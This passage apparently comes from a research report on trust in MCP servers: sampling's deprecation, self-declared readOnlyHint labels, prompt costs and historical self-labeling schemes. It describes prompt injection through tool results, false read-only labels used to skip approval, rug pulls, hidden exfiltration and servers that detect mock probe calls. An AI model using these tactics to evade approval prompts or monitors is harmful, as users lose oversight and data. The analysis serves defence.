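- It is complex to implement. A proper version needs human approval, rules for choosing a model, security measures and, since 2025, support for tool loops.
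- Few clients support it, although it has been in the protocol since the launch in November 2024.
- Servers that need a model can call a model provider directly, which also gives them full control over the choice of model.

Human approval made the feature harder to implement. It was only recommended, but Van Gent considers it necessary for a correct implementation, and he links the feature's complexity to its low adoption.

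Sampling still works, though new implementations SHOULD NOT adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives the earliest removal as the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027, under a policy that guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. Older server code may need changes before then, because sampling requests must now be sent inside an input_required result, as elicitation requests are. The TypeScript library's old function for sending a sampling request fails on a connection that uses the new revision.

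As a replacement, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, a page for users of the TypeScript library, advises server authors to call a model provider from inside the tool, with their own API key. It presents this as a one-line code change, but the change also reduces oversight. When summarize_notes calls a provider directly, the host sends a tools/call message and receives a summary. It doesn't receive the prompt or the model's response as such, so it can't offer either for review. Neither the proposal nor the migration advice adds another check to replace that review.

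Van Gent considers the effect on security "net positive" and expects no new security concerns. He has a good argument about the host's own model. Sampling let a server send text to that model and receive the output, which made prompt injection and data theft possible. Without sampling, a server loses this route, although it can still plant instructions in a tool's result, as in the test with the tax records.

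The reviews never covered everything a server did with a model. A server could always send the user's notes to a provider of its own choice, and the specification's sampling rules did not apply to that. Those rules protected the host's model and whatever the host added to the prompt. Without sampling, a dishonest server loses this way of reaching either one.

Users of honest servers that relied on sampling are worse off when those servers switch to calling a model provider directly. Previously, the host chose the model that received the notes, and the user could at least in principle read the prompt. Now the server's author chooses the provider, and the user may never learn which one it is, because MCP has no message in which the server must disclose it.

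Tool loops also become harder to see. For example, a tool called tidy_notes might run its own model inside the server, and that model might decide to delete a dozen notes. The host receives only one tool call, so it can ask the user for approval only once, before the model has picked the notes. With sampling, a careful host could show the user each of the model's decisions as it was made. The server can still ask about the twelve deletions through elicitation, but only if its author wrote the question and the host can show it.

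## Whether a server's own label can justify skipping a prompt

When a tool like tidy_notes selects which notes to delete within the server, the host receives only a single tool call and whatever the server's author wrote about the tool. If the author has set readOnlyHint to true and the host has no information about the author, it must either prompt the user or rely on an unverified label. Spahr-Summers asked what a client could do with a flag it can't trust. The answer depends on how often such labels are false, how much damage false labels cause, and how much a prompt disrupts the user.

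### When a prompt is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that a call to a tool labeled read-only does harm, d the chance that a person who sees a prompt stops the call, L the loss if nobody stops it, and c the cost of the prompt. On average a prompt saves q · d · L, so skipping it pays only if

q · d · L < c

This kind of calculation is older than agent protocols. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies it to a robot that can repair a fault on its own diagnosis or question a person first, and traces the idea to Howard's work on the value of information. In its example, the robot should ask if its diagnosis is right 40% of the time and act if it is right 80% of the time. The threshold between the two depends on the drawbacks of each option, so it shifts when asking becomes more or less burdensome. Whether the robot is above the threshold depends on its own accuracy, even if a better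 observer could have diagnosed the fault. Similarly, q depends on what the host knows about a tool, so two hosts can reasonably treat the same tool differently.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes in the cost c both the effort of answering and the time a task spends waiting for the person to become free. For example, an agent that works overnight might wait until morning for permission to list some notes.

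Suppose 1% of tools are malicious and all of them claim to be read-only, while 40% of honest tools are read-only and every honest tool is labeled correctly. Out of 10,000 tools, 100 are malicious and 3,960 are honest and read-only, so q, the malicious share of tools labeled read-only, is 100 in 4,060, or about 2.5%. If people stop half of the harmful calls they see (d = 0.5) and the loss from a harmful call is 1,000 times the burden of a prompt (L = 1,000c), a prompt prevents an expected loss of about 12c and the host should ask. If only one tool in 100,000 is malicious, a prompt prevents an expected loss of about c/80 and the host may skip it. The break-even point is roughly one malicious tool in 1,250.

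The 40% figure is an assumption, and halving it would roughly double q. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a census of remote servers in which at least 52.8% of tools carried the read-only label, or at least 26.0% when one dominant publisher is excluded.

### Honest mistakes and good disguises

Authors also mislabel tools by accident. If 1% of the non-malicious tools that change things are wrongly marked read-only, about 0.6% of all tools have the label by mistake. If one tool in 100,000 is malicious, there are about 600 accidental mislabels for every deliberate one.

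| Malicious tools | Honest mislabeling | q | A prompt saves | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | none | 2.5% | 12c | ask |
| 1 in 100,000 | none | 0.0025% | 0.01c | skip |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1%, every call harmful | 1.5% | 7.4c | ask |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1%, one call in 100 harmful | 0.02% | 0.09c | skip |

The third row is too pessimistic, since a tool that overwrites files usually overwrites the file the user intended. With these numbers, asking the user for approval is worthwhile once more than about 13% of calls to mislabeled tools do harm.

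Enough tool descriptions leave things out to make the 1% plausible. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools and found that 9.93% had descriptions that didn't match their code. About a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly 2.5% of all tools, involved undeclared side effects. They illustrate this with a weather tool that also stores which cities the user asks about. They checked descriptions, not annotations, and counted mismatches whether or not they were deliberate.

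Estimates of malice are less certain. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers in the official registry for tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model and found none, which puts the rate of overt cases below about 0.027%. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, identified six suspicious descriptions in the registry mcp.so, four of which were demonstrations. Both results suggest a rate below the break-even point, but a false readOnlyHint contains no suspicious wording to detect. Past counts may also be a poor guide to what happens once labels more often determine whether the user is prompted, because most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step by default, so a malicious server gains nothing there from a false label.

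The value of d is also uncertain, and it is probably lower when the server is malicious. If a malicious tool is called list_notes, the prompt shows a harmless name and harmless arguments, so the user has little reason to refuse. In the first row of the table, a prompt stops being worthwhile once people catch fewer than about 4% of harmful calls. Prompts are therefore a weak defense against a malicious server, and the host needs another one. It should not let the best-disguised tools through just because users rarely catch them. Prompts work better against accidental mislabeling, because a user who sees delete_note may object whatever the label says.

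### Labels that add caution

Believing a false read-only label does far more harm than believing a false destructive one. If a server wrongly marks a harmless tool as destructive, the user sees a needless prompt, a loss of c. If it wrongly marks a destructive tool as read-only and the host skips the prompt, the user loses protection worth d · L for each harmful call, or 500c in the example. A dishonest operator also has little to gain from marking a tool as destructive, since that draws attention to it. A host can therefore act on a destructive label without knowing who wrote it, but it needs a reason to believe a read-only label before skipping the prompt.

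But needless warnings can also do harm by making users less careful. If they lower d from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected loss rises by about 2.5c for every call with a 2.5% chance of harm. A dishonest server could mark all its tools as destructive to get the user into the habit of clicking "allow". *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes consent fatigue in its catalog of threats to MCP systems.

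The asymmetry is also little help to a host that already follows the specification's cautious defaults, because such a host can skip prompts only by trusting the labels that a dishonest server would fake. It would have many prompts to skip. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no annotations on 58.8% of tools. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every application prompted unless a label declared the tool safe, the share of application-and-tool pairings in which a destructive tool runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also be prompted in 82.6% of pairings with tools that had looked destructive and weren't, up from 32.5%.

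Warning labels are most useful in hosts that don't normally prompt for approval. In these hosts, prompting for every tool marked destructive would add some protection, and a false label could at worst cause extra prompts.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message before the receiver acts. Economists now call this cheap talk, because sending the message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff. If the two sides want similar outcomes, the sender reveals roughly where the truth lies, and is more precise the closer their interests are. If their interests conflict enough, the receiver learns nothing.

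An honest author and the user both want few pointless prompts and no accidental deletions. A malicious operator wants the host to skip the prompt whatever the tool does. The host receives the same "true" from both, so what it can infer depends on the share of tools that are malicious. In the example with 1% malicious tools, the label is decent evidence against accidents but also slight evidence of malice. It lowers the chance that a tool can change something from about 60% to 2.5%, but raises the chance that the tool is malicious from 1% to 2.5%, because every malicious tool has the label and most honest tools don't.

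Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a signal can be credible even when interests conflict. Employers can't observe an applicant's future productivity, but they can observe education. If education is easier for productive people to get, it can separate them from others even if it teaches nothing useful for the job. The signal must be harder to produce for the people who would misuse it. Setting readOnlyHint to true takes an honest author and a liar the same few keystrokes, so the label needs support from something that a liar would find hard to produce.

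### Operators, penalties and store review

A known operator has more to lose by lying than an anonymous one. Lying is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A company with customers and a legal address can lose business and be held liable in court, while an anonymous publisher can register another name. Most publishers don't have much of a reputation to protect. In Kraishan's census, the median server had one star on GitHub, and the oldest registry record was eleven months old. Stars are also a poor guide to safety, since he found no correlation between a server's stars and the number of security weaknesses in its code.

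The specification does little to deter anyone from deliberately mislabeling a tool. Its schema warns that hints might not describe a tool faithfully, so a false hint arguably doesn't break a rule. Penalties would have to come from contracts, courts or a store that removes offenders. Penalties would also do less to prevent honest mistakes, which reputable companies make too.

A store could check labels before it lists a tool, but automated review has a poor record so far. *After the Party* (2026) examined a marketplace of skills, which are add-ons for the OpenClaw agent. Its three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of 61,990 listings, and the best one caught about 61% of the listings that a reference standard flagged. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts the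 researchers checked by hand were correct.

A scanner that reads only what the server declares is even worse. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), Cisco's scanner, which inspected the tool lists that servers sent, detected 15.9% of the sessions with a tampered server and had a false-alarm rate of 16.3%. These rates are almost equal, so neither an alarm nor a clean result should change the estimate of q. Human reviewers who read the code might do much better, but their verdict would apply only to the version they read.

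### Signatures and pins

A digital signature proves who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its label is true. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool did this job, but its hidden code, which the signature also covered, kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and included it in a later request to the text-recognition service.

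Signatures make the other safeguards work better. If the host can tell that a label came from a particular company, that company's reputation and contracts are at stake, and an impostor can't pose as it. But even if the operator of an internet server signs the tool definition, the host can't check which code runs behind it, because the user never receives the program.

Pinning a tool's definition protects against later changes. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes the "rug pull", in which a provider wins approval for a harmless tool and then alters it. Many clients remember the approval by the tool's name and don't check the definition again. *ETDI* proposes signed, versioned definitions, so that a change requires new approval. Even without signatures, a client can store a cryptographic fingerprint of the definition, including its annotations, and ask for approval again if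 the fingerprint changes.

Pinning also makes asking worthwhile at a much lower q when one approval covers many calls. If the user approves list_notes once and the agent then calls it 50 times, the burden of asking is c/50 per call. Frequent updates reduce this benefit. Among the 8,900 registry servers with more than one version, Kraishan found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, a server's internet address had moved to a different host. He assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

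Pinning a tool's definition also can't detect a change in the code behind it, and pinning the software version can miss changes too. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the same calls to 59 tools over eleven weeks and found that seven gave different responses even though their versions were pinned. None of the changes looked malicious, and three of the seven were weather tools with legitimate updates.

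### Reading the code and testing the tool

The most direct check is to compare the label with the code. Shi and colleagues built a checker that collects the code a tool can reach. It asks a language model once whether the code and description agree and once whether they conflict, then uses a third question to settle any disagreement between the two answers. On 400 hand-checked tools, 96% of its alarms were correct and it found 97% of the mismatches. The 97% is inflated because half of the sample consisted of tools the checker had already flagged. It missed 5 mismatches among the 200 tools it had passed. At that rate across all the tools it audited, it would have found about 83% of the mismatches.

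If a checker did equally well on annotations, it would cut the 1% mislabeling rate to about 0.17%. In the third row of the table, a prompt would then save about 1.3c instead of 7.4c, so asking would still be slightly better. Malicious authors would be harder to catch than careless ones because they can disguise their code. The host also needs the source code and, for a remote server, assurance that the operator is running the published version.

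Behavioral probing doesn't need the server's source code. *MCPShield* (2026) makes trial calls with invented arguments before the host accepts a server, then scores whether the results fit the description. Each call carries a flag marking it as a mock, and a server built to deceive could match its description until the test is over if it can read the flag. Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead record a tool's responses while they trust it and later repeat a secret selection of the calls. In an experiment with altered servers, their check reduced tasks with corrupted results from 15 of 16 to 9. The remaining corruption came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behavior.

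Read-only labels are especially awkward to probe. A tool can return a correct list of notes while deleting one, and a test that covers only the response will pass it. Probing also runs the tool, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that the test calls must be read-only or confined to a sandbox. A host that doesn't know whether a tool is read-only therefore has to probe it in a sandbox.

### Making the label true

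A sandbox removes the need to trust the label. If a local server runs in a container that can't write to the user's files, its tools can't delete those files, however the author labeled them. The Model Context Protocol blog describes this as the difference between a hint, which informs a decision, and a contract, which enforces it. When an annotation is useful only if it is true, the maintainers want the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime to do its job instead.

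The label can still be useful as a request. A host's developers could let every tool marked read-only run without prompts but also without permission to write. A tool that really is read-only would work normally under this rule. A mislabeled one would fail the first time it tried to write, which would give its author a reason to correct the label. A malicious tool would be unable to do the damage its author was hiding. This meets Spence's condition, because the label now puts a dishonest author at a much greater disadvantage than an honest one.

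Blocking writes doesn't prevent leaks. Aun and colleagues tested 91 malicious tool variants against a list of permitted internet destinations. The list stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own address and none of the 20 that used a permitted one. Their alternative runs each call in disposable copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the other defenses they tried leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Their design still requires someone to decide which data each destination may receive.

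A host can't sandbox a server on someone else's machine, but it can limit what it gives that server. If the user grants a remote notes service a read-only access token, the service can't use that token to delete a note.

### Ignoring the label or weighing it

The case for ignoring untrusted labels is that they only repeat what the host already believes about the server. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy, a developer, points out that nothing in the protocol distinguishes a careful author from a liar. Once a host has decided that a server is honest, the label can help it sort tools or write clearer prompts. Until then, gyorgy would rely on the choice of servers, sandboxes, network rules and outside scanners for security. This policy is simple and doesn't require estimating q. The maintainers largely agree about the read-only hint, writing on their blog that it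 "isn't actionable" when it comes from an untrusted server.

The same post also argues for using hints as one input among several. A policy engine, which is software that applies an organization's rules to each call, can combine hints with other signals, so the hints don't have to be perfectly reliable. This works only if the other signals are independent of the hints. The tool's name, title and description come from the same server, so their agreement with the hints doesn't show that the hints are accurate. The publisher's verified identity, a check of the code and the host's own record of what data the session has touched are better evidence.

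How far a host should rely on the label depends mostly on L, the loss if the tool is malicious. A weather tool that receives only a city's name and runs in a sandbox can't do much harm. If L is at most 50c, skipping the prompt is the better choice even when one tool in 100 is malicious. If a tool can reach all of a user's files and L is 100,000c, the host should ask even when only one in 100,000 is malicious. No existing count of servers can measure a rate that low, so an unknown author's label shouldn't be enough to skip the prompt for tools with that kind of access.

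## What earlier self-declared labels and permissions achieved

MCP annotations date only from March 2025, so there is little direct evidence of what happens when software relies on them. Makers of websites, phone apps and browser extensions have been describing their own products for longer, and researchers have checked many of those descriptions for accuracy.

| System | Who writes the declaration | Who acts on it | What enforces it |
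|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP safe methods | Web developer | Browsers, search crawlers, prefetching programs | Nothing |
| P3P compact policies | Website operator | Internet Explorer | Nothing in the software |
| App privacy labels | App developer | People choosing an app | Store rules, with little checking |
| Android permissions | App developer | Android and the phone's owner | Android |
| Extension manifests | Extension developer | The browser, its user and the store | The browser |
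| MCP annotations | Server author | The host | Nothing |

### Safe methods and the Web Accelerator

HTTP has had something like readOnlyHint for decades. Every request names a method, such as GET to retrieve a page or POST to submit a form. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, calls GET and three other methods "safe" because a client that uses them does not request or expect any change on the server. Developers can therefore let search crawlers and prefetching programs follow links without worrying that they will do harm.

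The standard notes that a developer can still build a page that deletes something in response to a GET. Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, the version in force in 2005, only recommended against this, stating that GET SHOULD NOT do anything except retrieve. Many developers put "delete" and "log out" behind ordinary links anyway, which send a GET when clicked. This rarely caused trouble while people did the clicking, and a small script in the page often displayed "Are you sure?" first.

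Then Google released Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing feel faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Jason (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, a post on the blog of the software company 37signals, writes that customers had reported pages disappearing from Backpack, one of the company's web applications. The accelerator was requesting every link on the page, including the delete links, and ignoring the confirmation scripts. It worked from inside the user's browser, so requiring a login didn't keep it out. 37signals began refusing any request with a header that marked it as a prefetch. eWeek reported that a few users had also complained of deleted accounts.

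Not everyone could reproduce the problem. One developer who commented on the post found that the accelerator prefetched only links explicitly marked for prefetching. Another suspected that Google was serving users stored copies of each other's pages, so one user could click a delete link meant for another. Google told eWeek that it would contact affected sites about their caching settings and work on its own fix.

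Much of the argument in the comments was about the word SHOULD. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals wrote that many developers had taken SHOULD NOT to allow exceptions for good reasons, and had counted a login page as one. Ryan Tomayko, another developer, replied that ignoring the standard always eventually limits which programs can use a site. In *Breaking the Web We Have*, Bicking thought that people like Tomayko paid too much attention to HTTP and too little to the web as it was. Bicking added that many old sites had unsafe links and nobody to maintain them, so expecting their owners to fix the links was unrealistic. A commenter on the 37signals post pointed out that even Google's Blogger service put comment deletion behind a plain link.

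These developers did not have to be dishonest for the convention to fail. Their mislabeled links caused almost no trouble until a popular client relied on the label, and then many sites had the same problem in the same week. A large MCP host that started skipping prompts for tools labeled read-only would be taking the risk Google took. Server authors who leave confirmation to the host run a similar risk, because the confirmation scripts worked only in clients that ran them.

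The convention survived the episode and became firmer. Fielding now states that if a link's address selects an unsafe action, the site's owner MUST disable that action for safe methods. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) added another safe method in June 2026. The convention probably survived partly because a site that breaks the rule loses its own data when crawlers and prefetchers follow its links. A tool author who wrongly sets readOnlyHint to true may never find out, because the tool still works and produces fewer prompts.

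HTTP is also more careful than MCP about repeating requests. A client SHOULD NOT automatically retry a method that is unsafe to repeat unless it has a way to know that the retry is harmless. MCP's rule for broken connections lacks this restriction. *The Safe Response Header Field* (1998), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defined a header that let a server declare that repeating a particular request was safe, even if the request was a POST. As with MCP's defaults, a client had to treat a missing header as "unsafe", except for GET and HEAD requests. The header is probably the closest ancestor of MCP's hints. The IETF moved it to "Historic" status in December 2021.

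### P3P and the reward for a false label

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) shows what can happen when software rewards an unchecked label. The World Wide Web Consortium published the standard in 2002 so that browsers could read websites' privacy policies. A site could summarize its use of cookies in a compact policy, a string of three- and four-letter codes, and was also supposed to publish a full policy.

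According to *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010), Internet Explorer 6 to 8 by default rejected third-party cookies, meaning those from a company other than the site the user was visiting, if they had no compact policy. The browser also rejected them if the policy stated that personal information was collected without giving the user a choice. A site that sent no codes could therefore lose its cookies, while a site that sent acceptable codes kept them even if the codes were false.

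An MCP host that skips prompts only for tools marked read-only offers server authors much the same deal.

Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 web addresses and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34%. They counted only errors that a program could detect, such as made-up codes, missing codes and codes that contradicted each other. Of the policies with errors, 98% left the site's cookies unblocked. Internet Explorer checked for forbidden combinations of codes and ignored codes it didn't recognize, so a site's entire policy could be an invented code, such as Amazon's "AMZN" or, in 2009, Facebook's "HONK".

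Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but the researchers concluded that most came from people trying to get past the cookie filter. They traced two common policies to their sources:

- Microsoft's own support site recommended the codes CAO PSA OUR as a workaround for blocked cookies. The policy is invalid because it leaves out required information, and it appeared 2,756 times.
- A post on the O'Reilly blog offered a longer string that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". It appeared 4,360 times and contained no detectable error. The researchers examined 30 sites that used it and could find a readable privacy policy at only 15 of them. None of the 15 properly matched the codes.

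The second string is more worrying for MCP. Stricter browser validation would have caught "AMZN" but not a well-formed policy copied from a blog. Leon and colleagues expected validation to reduce the errors they could detect and possibly increase the ones they couldn't. Validation can't catch an inaccurate readOnlyHint either, because its only possible values, true and false, are both well formed.

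The P3P standard required sites to make compact policy statements in good faith, and in 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. By the time of the study, however, the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against anyone over a false machine-readable policy. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies (34%) had errors, the same rate as in the whole sample.

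The share of policies with errors falls from 34% to 24% if each domain is counted only once, because six domains with many sites together accounted for about 40% of the faulty policies. But an automated count of errors misses every false policy that is valid, so the share of misleading policies could easily have been higher.

### Privacy labels in app stores

Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, observed that newer proposals for simple privacy symbols resembled the discussions of the 1990s. Apple introduced its own privacy labels in December 2020, and Google added a Data Safety section to its Play store in 2022. In both stores, the developer fills in a form about what data the app collects and why. The store shows the answers to people deciding whether to install the app, but the answers don't change what the app can do.

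Audits that ran the apps and watched their behavior found that most labels were inaccurate. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested 5,102 iPhone apps and found that 3,423 (67%) had labels that didn't match the data they sent. Apple says it does not verify the labels. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) found at least one discrepancy in 81% of almost 5,000 Android apps. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset and found violations in 188 of the 247 that sent any network traffic. It checked three kinds of disclosure, and the privacy labels had the most violations.

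These rates probably overstate the problem. Xiao and colleagues couldn't run all 366,685 apps they had collected, so they selected apps that used sensitive functions and apps whose labels already conflicted with their privacy policies. Arkalakis and colleagues counted any undisclosed access to data as a discrepancy, although Google exempts several cases, including data that never leaves the phone. They regard these exemptions as loopholes, which is a fair criticism of Google, but developers who used them weren't necessarily being dishonest.

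Other researchers compared the labels with the same developers' privacy policies. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) found at least one mismatch in over 90% of 6,051 Android apps, mostly because the label left out something the policy mentioned. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found such mismatches in 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. A mismatch shows that one of the two documents is wrong or vague, but not which one, so Silva and colleagues also searched the games' code for places where it might use sensitive data. The policies covered 66.8% of these potential uses, while the labels, the short form that people might actually read, covered only 36.4%.

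Many of the errors seem to come from confusion. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), a study that contacted more than 3,500 developers, found that some labels reported too much data collection and others too little. Developers gain nothing by exaggerating how much data they collect. Silva and colleagues also cite a comparison of over 100,000 apps available in both Apple's and Google's stores, which found that 60% described their practices differently in each store.

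Developers are often confused about code they didn't write. Most apps include ready-made components for advertising or usage statistics, and the developer has to declare what these collect. Xiao and colleagues examined the labeling instructions from 18 suppliers of such components and found 14 of them incomplete, wrong or vague. Flurry, for instance, collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its instructions omitted location. On Android, Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of discrepancies to outside components and the other 41% to the app's own code. MCP server authors can make the same mistake if they label a tool read-only without knowing everything an underlying library or web service does.

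These findings bear on the earlier example's assumption that honest authors mislabel tools at a rate of 1%. If losses are as assumed there and one in 100 calls to a mislabeled tool does harm, a host should start asking for approval once about one in six of the tools that change something is falsely labeled read-only. The privacy audits all found error rates far above one in six, but they counted an app as wrong if any of dozens of answers was wrong, while readOnlyHint is a single answer about one tool. Shi and colleagues found undeclared side effects in roughly 2.5% of MCP tools, which is probably a better guide, at least until hosts give authors a stronger reason to claim that their tools are read-only.

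### Permissions that the system enforces

An Android app also comes with a declaration from its developer, but Android enforces it. The declaration is a file in the app, called the manifest, that lists the permissions the app may use, such as access to contacts or location. If the manifest doesn't list contacts, Android refuses the app's attempts to read them. Browsers enforce extension manifests the same way.

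App permissions reverse the incentive that ruined P3P, under which a website could keep more of its cookies by claiming to collect less data. An app that requests fewer permissions can do less, so leaving one out of the manifest to look harmless only breaks the app. MCP hints have the same incentive as P3P because they don't limit what a tool can do, and a false hint can let a tool run without an approval prompt.

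Google Play has displayed permissions and self-declared labels side by side. The store generates an app's permission list from its manifest, while the Data Safety section is based on the developer's answers. Arkalakis and colleagues recount that Google removed the permission list when it introduced Data Safety, then restored it after developers objected.

Enforcement doesn't always prevent apps from bypassing permissions or requesting ones they don't need. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) found popular apps that used side channels to obtain locations and device identifiers without the required permissions. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) found that about a third of 940 apps requested permissions they didn't use, often because Android's documentation was poor. An unused permission does no harm by itself, but it gives more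 power to anyone who takes over the app and makes the permission list less informative for the user.

Early versions of Android made people accept all of an app's permissions before installing it, but few read them. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The permissions still protected people who ignored them, because an app without the contacts permission couldn't read anyone's contacts. By contrast, people who ignore an MCP approval prompt may have no other protection.

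Since 2015, Android has asked for sensitive permissions while the app is running, and users can refuse one and keep the app. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) suggests that people wanted this control. The study recorded how apps used permissions on 36 people's phones and then asked the owners about it. At least 80% of them would have blocked at least one request, and together they wanted to block over a third of the requests.

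Asking for permission at the right moment didn't ensure that users understood what they were granting. Arkalakis and colleagues cite later research in which most users couldn't accurately work out what each permission group covered. They also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to refuse when the prompt described in detail what personal information the app would get. That result favors MCP prompts that show the exact note or file over those that show only a tool's name.

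### What extension manifests add

In 2010, Firefox extensions, which are small add-ons such as ad blockers, ran with all of the browser's powers. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Felt and colleagues (2010) reviewed 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% did not need all of them. They proposed that each extension declare the websites and browser functions it needs and that the browser block the rest. Google Chrome adopted this system.

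An extension's developer chooses the limit on its access, and that limit can be very high. An ad blocker has to read and change almost every page the user visits, and the same permission would let a malicious extension copy passwords from those pages. The manifest and the warning Chrome shows before installation are accurate in both cases. Users can learn from the warning how much access the extension would have, but not how it will use that access.

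According to Google's documentation for extension developers, Chrome also disables an extension when an update requests permissions that call for a new warning, and keeps it disabled until the user accepts them. This is similar to asking for approval again when a tool's definition changes, except that Chrome enforces it. The rule gives developers who expect to need more access later a reason to request it at the start, so that they don't lose users when they update. It also doesn't stop an update from misusing permissions the extension already has.

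Users depend on the store to detect malicious browser extensions. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes the review system for Google's Chrome Web Store, which detected 9,523 malicious extensions over three years, nearly 10% of all submissions. The store removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation, but fewer than 100 that escaped immediate detection reached more than 50 million users.

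The 10% figure is a useful check on the scans of MCP servers that found almost no malicious tool descriptions. It comes from a store whose huge audience gave attackers a lot to gain, and it measures what people submitted, not what users found in the store. If MCP registries become equally attractive to attackers, the earlier example's pessimistic assumption of one malicious tool in 100 may be too low.

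### When the program doesn't choose

Phone apps and extensions differ from MCP tools in what controls when they act. An app's own code controls when it reads the contacts, and the developer who requested the permission wrote or chose that code. The author of delete_note decides what the tool does, but the host's language model controls when it runs and with which title, and a prompt injection can influence both.

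Even an enforced manifest would therefore not have protected the tax records in the test by Yao and colleagues. The notes server needed permission to delete notes, the user had good reason to grant it, and the tool worked as its author intended. Permissions can limit what a harmful program does, but they are much less useful when somebody else calls a sound program at the wrong moment.

Limits on single programs also don't restrict what an agent can do by combining several. One server might read private notes but have no internet access, and another might send email but have no access to the notes. An agent connected to both can read a note and email it to a stranger while each server stays within its own limits.

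Run-time permission prompts also transfer poorly from phones to agents. On a phone, the request for the camera often appears just after the user has tapped a camera button, so the user can tell what caused it. An agent may reach a tool call twenty steps after the user's last message, when the cause may be less clear. Android can also reasonably remember some answers, because one use of the camera in a video-calling app is much like the next, but a remembered approval for execute_sql would cover every later query, harmless or not.

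The Web Accelerator is a closer match to MCP because there, too, third-party software chose to run operations that neither the site's developer nor the user had asked for. But 37signals could recognize the accelerator's requests by their header and refuse them, while an MCP server has no similar way to recognize calls that the user didn't want.

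## Counts of how published servers label their tools

MCP annotations are optional, unlike the privacy labels that app stores require from every developer, so researchers have mostly counted how many tools have any annotations. In three counts from 2026, the share was 74%, 41% and 18%. There is much less evidence on whether the annotations are accurate.

### Remote servers in the official registry

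Trofimov and Novikov made the largest count, in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. On July 27, 2026, they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out the 9,454 that had no internet address, because testing those would have meant running strangers' code, and sent the other 9,234 an anonymous tools/list request. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. The responses listed 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server, and the researchers did not call any of them.

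Overall, 74.0% of the tools had at least one of the four behavior hints, and 61.7% had all four. But one publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) through 1,274 servers, and each of its tools had all four hints. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four.

Pipeworx's template also accounts for most of the uniformity in the data. The most common combination of values (read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat, open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from other publishers. Tools from other publishers most often had no hints (47.2%). Among servers that used hints and had several tools, 76.7% used more than one combination, although the median server gave a single combination to about four-fifths of its tools.

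The destructive hint was present on 65.8% of tools, mostly on tools marked read-only, where it has no meaning. It was meaningful on 12.9% of all tools, and only 3.1% of all tools were marked destructive. Excluding Pipeworx barely changes the last two figures.

Far more than 3.1% of tools may be destructive. Model Context Protocol's (2026) blog post on annotations advises authors to mark tools that are read-only, additive or closed-domain, since these values differ from the defaults. An author who follows this advice can leave a deletion tool unlabeled and rely on the host to assume it is destructive. Yao and colleagues listed all the tools in 40 code repositories and judged 319 of 1,519 (21%) to be destructive, including tools that send messages or run commands. They estimate that about 20% of destructive tools have a destructive label and no other server-side safeguard. That would be roughly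 4% of all tools, close to the 3.1% in the registry, but the 20% figure could be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

### Local servers and popular servers

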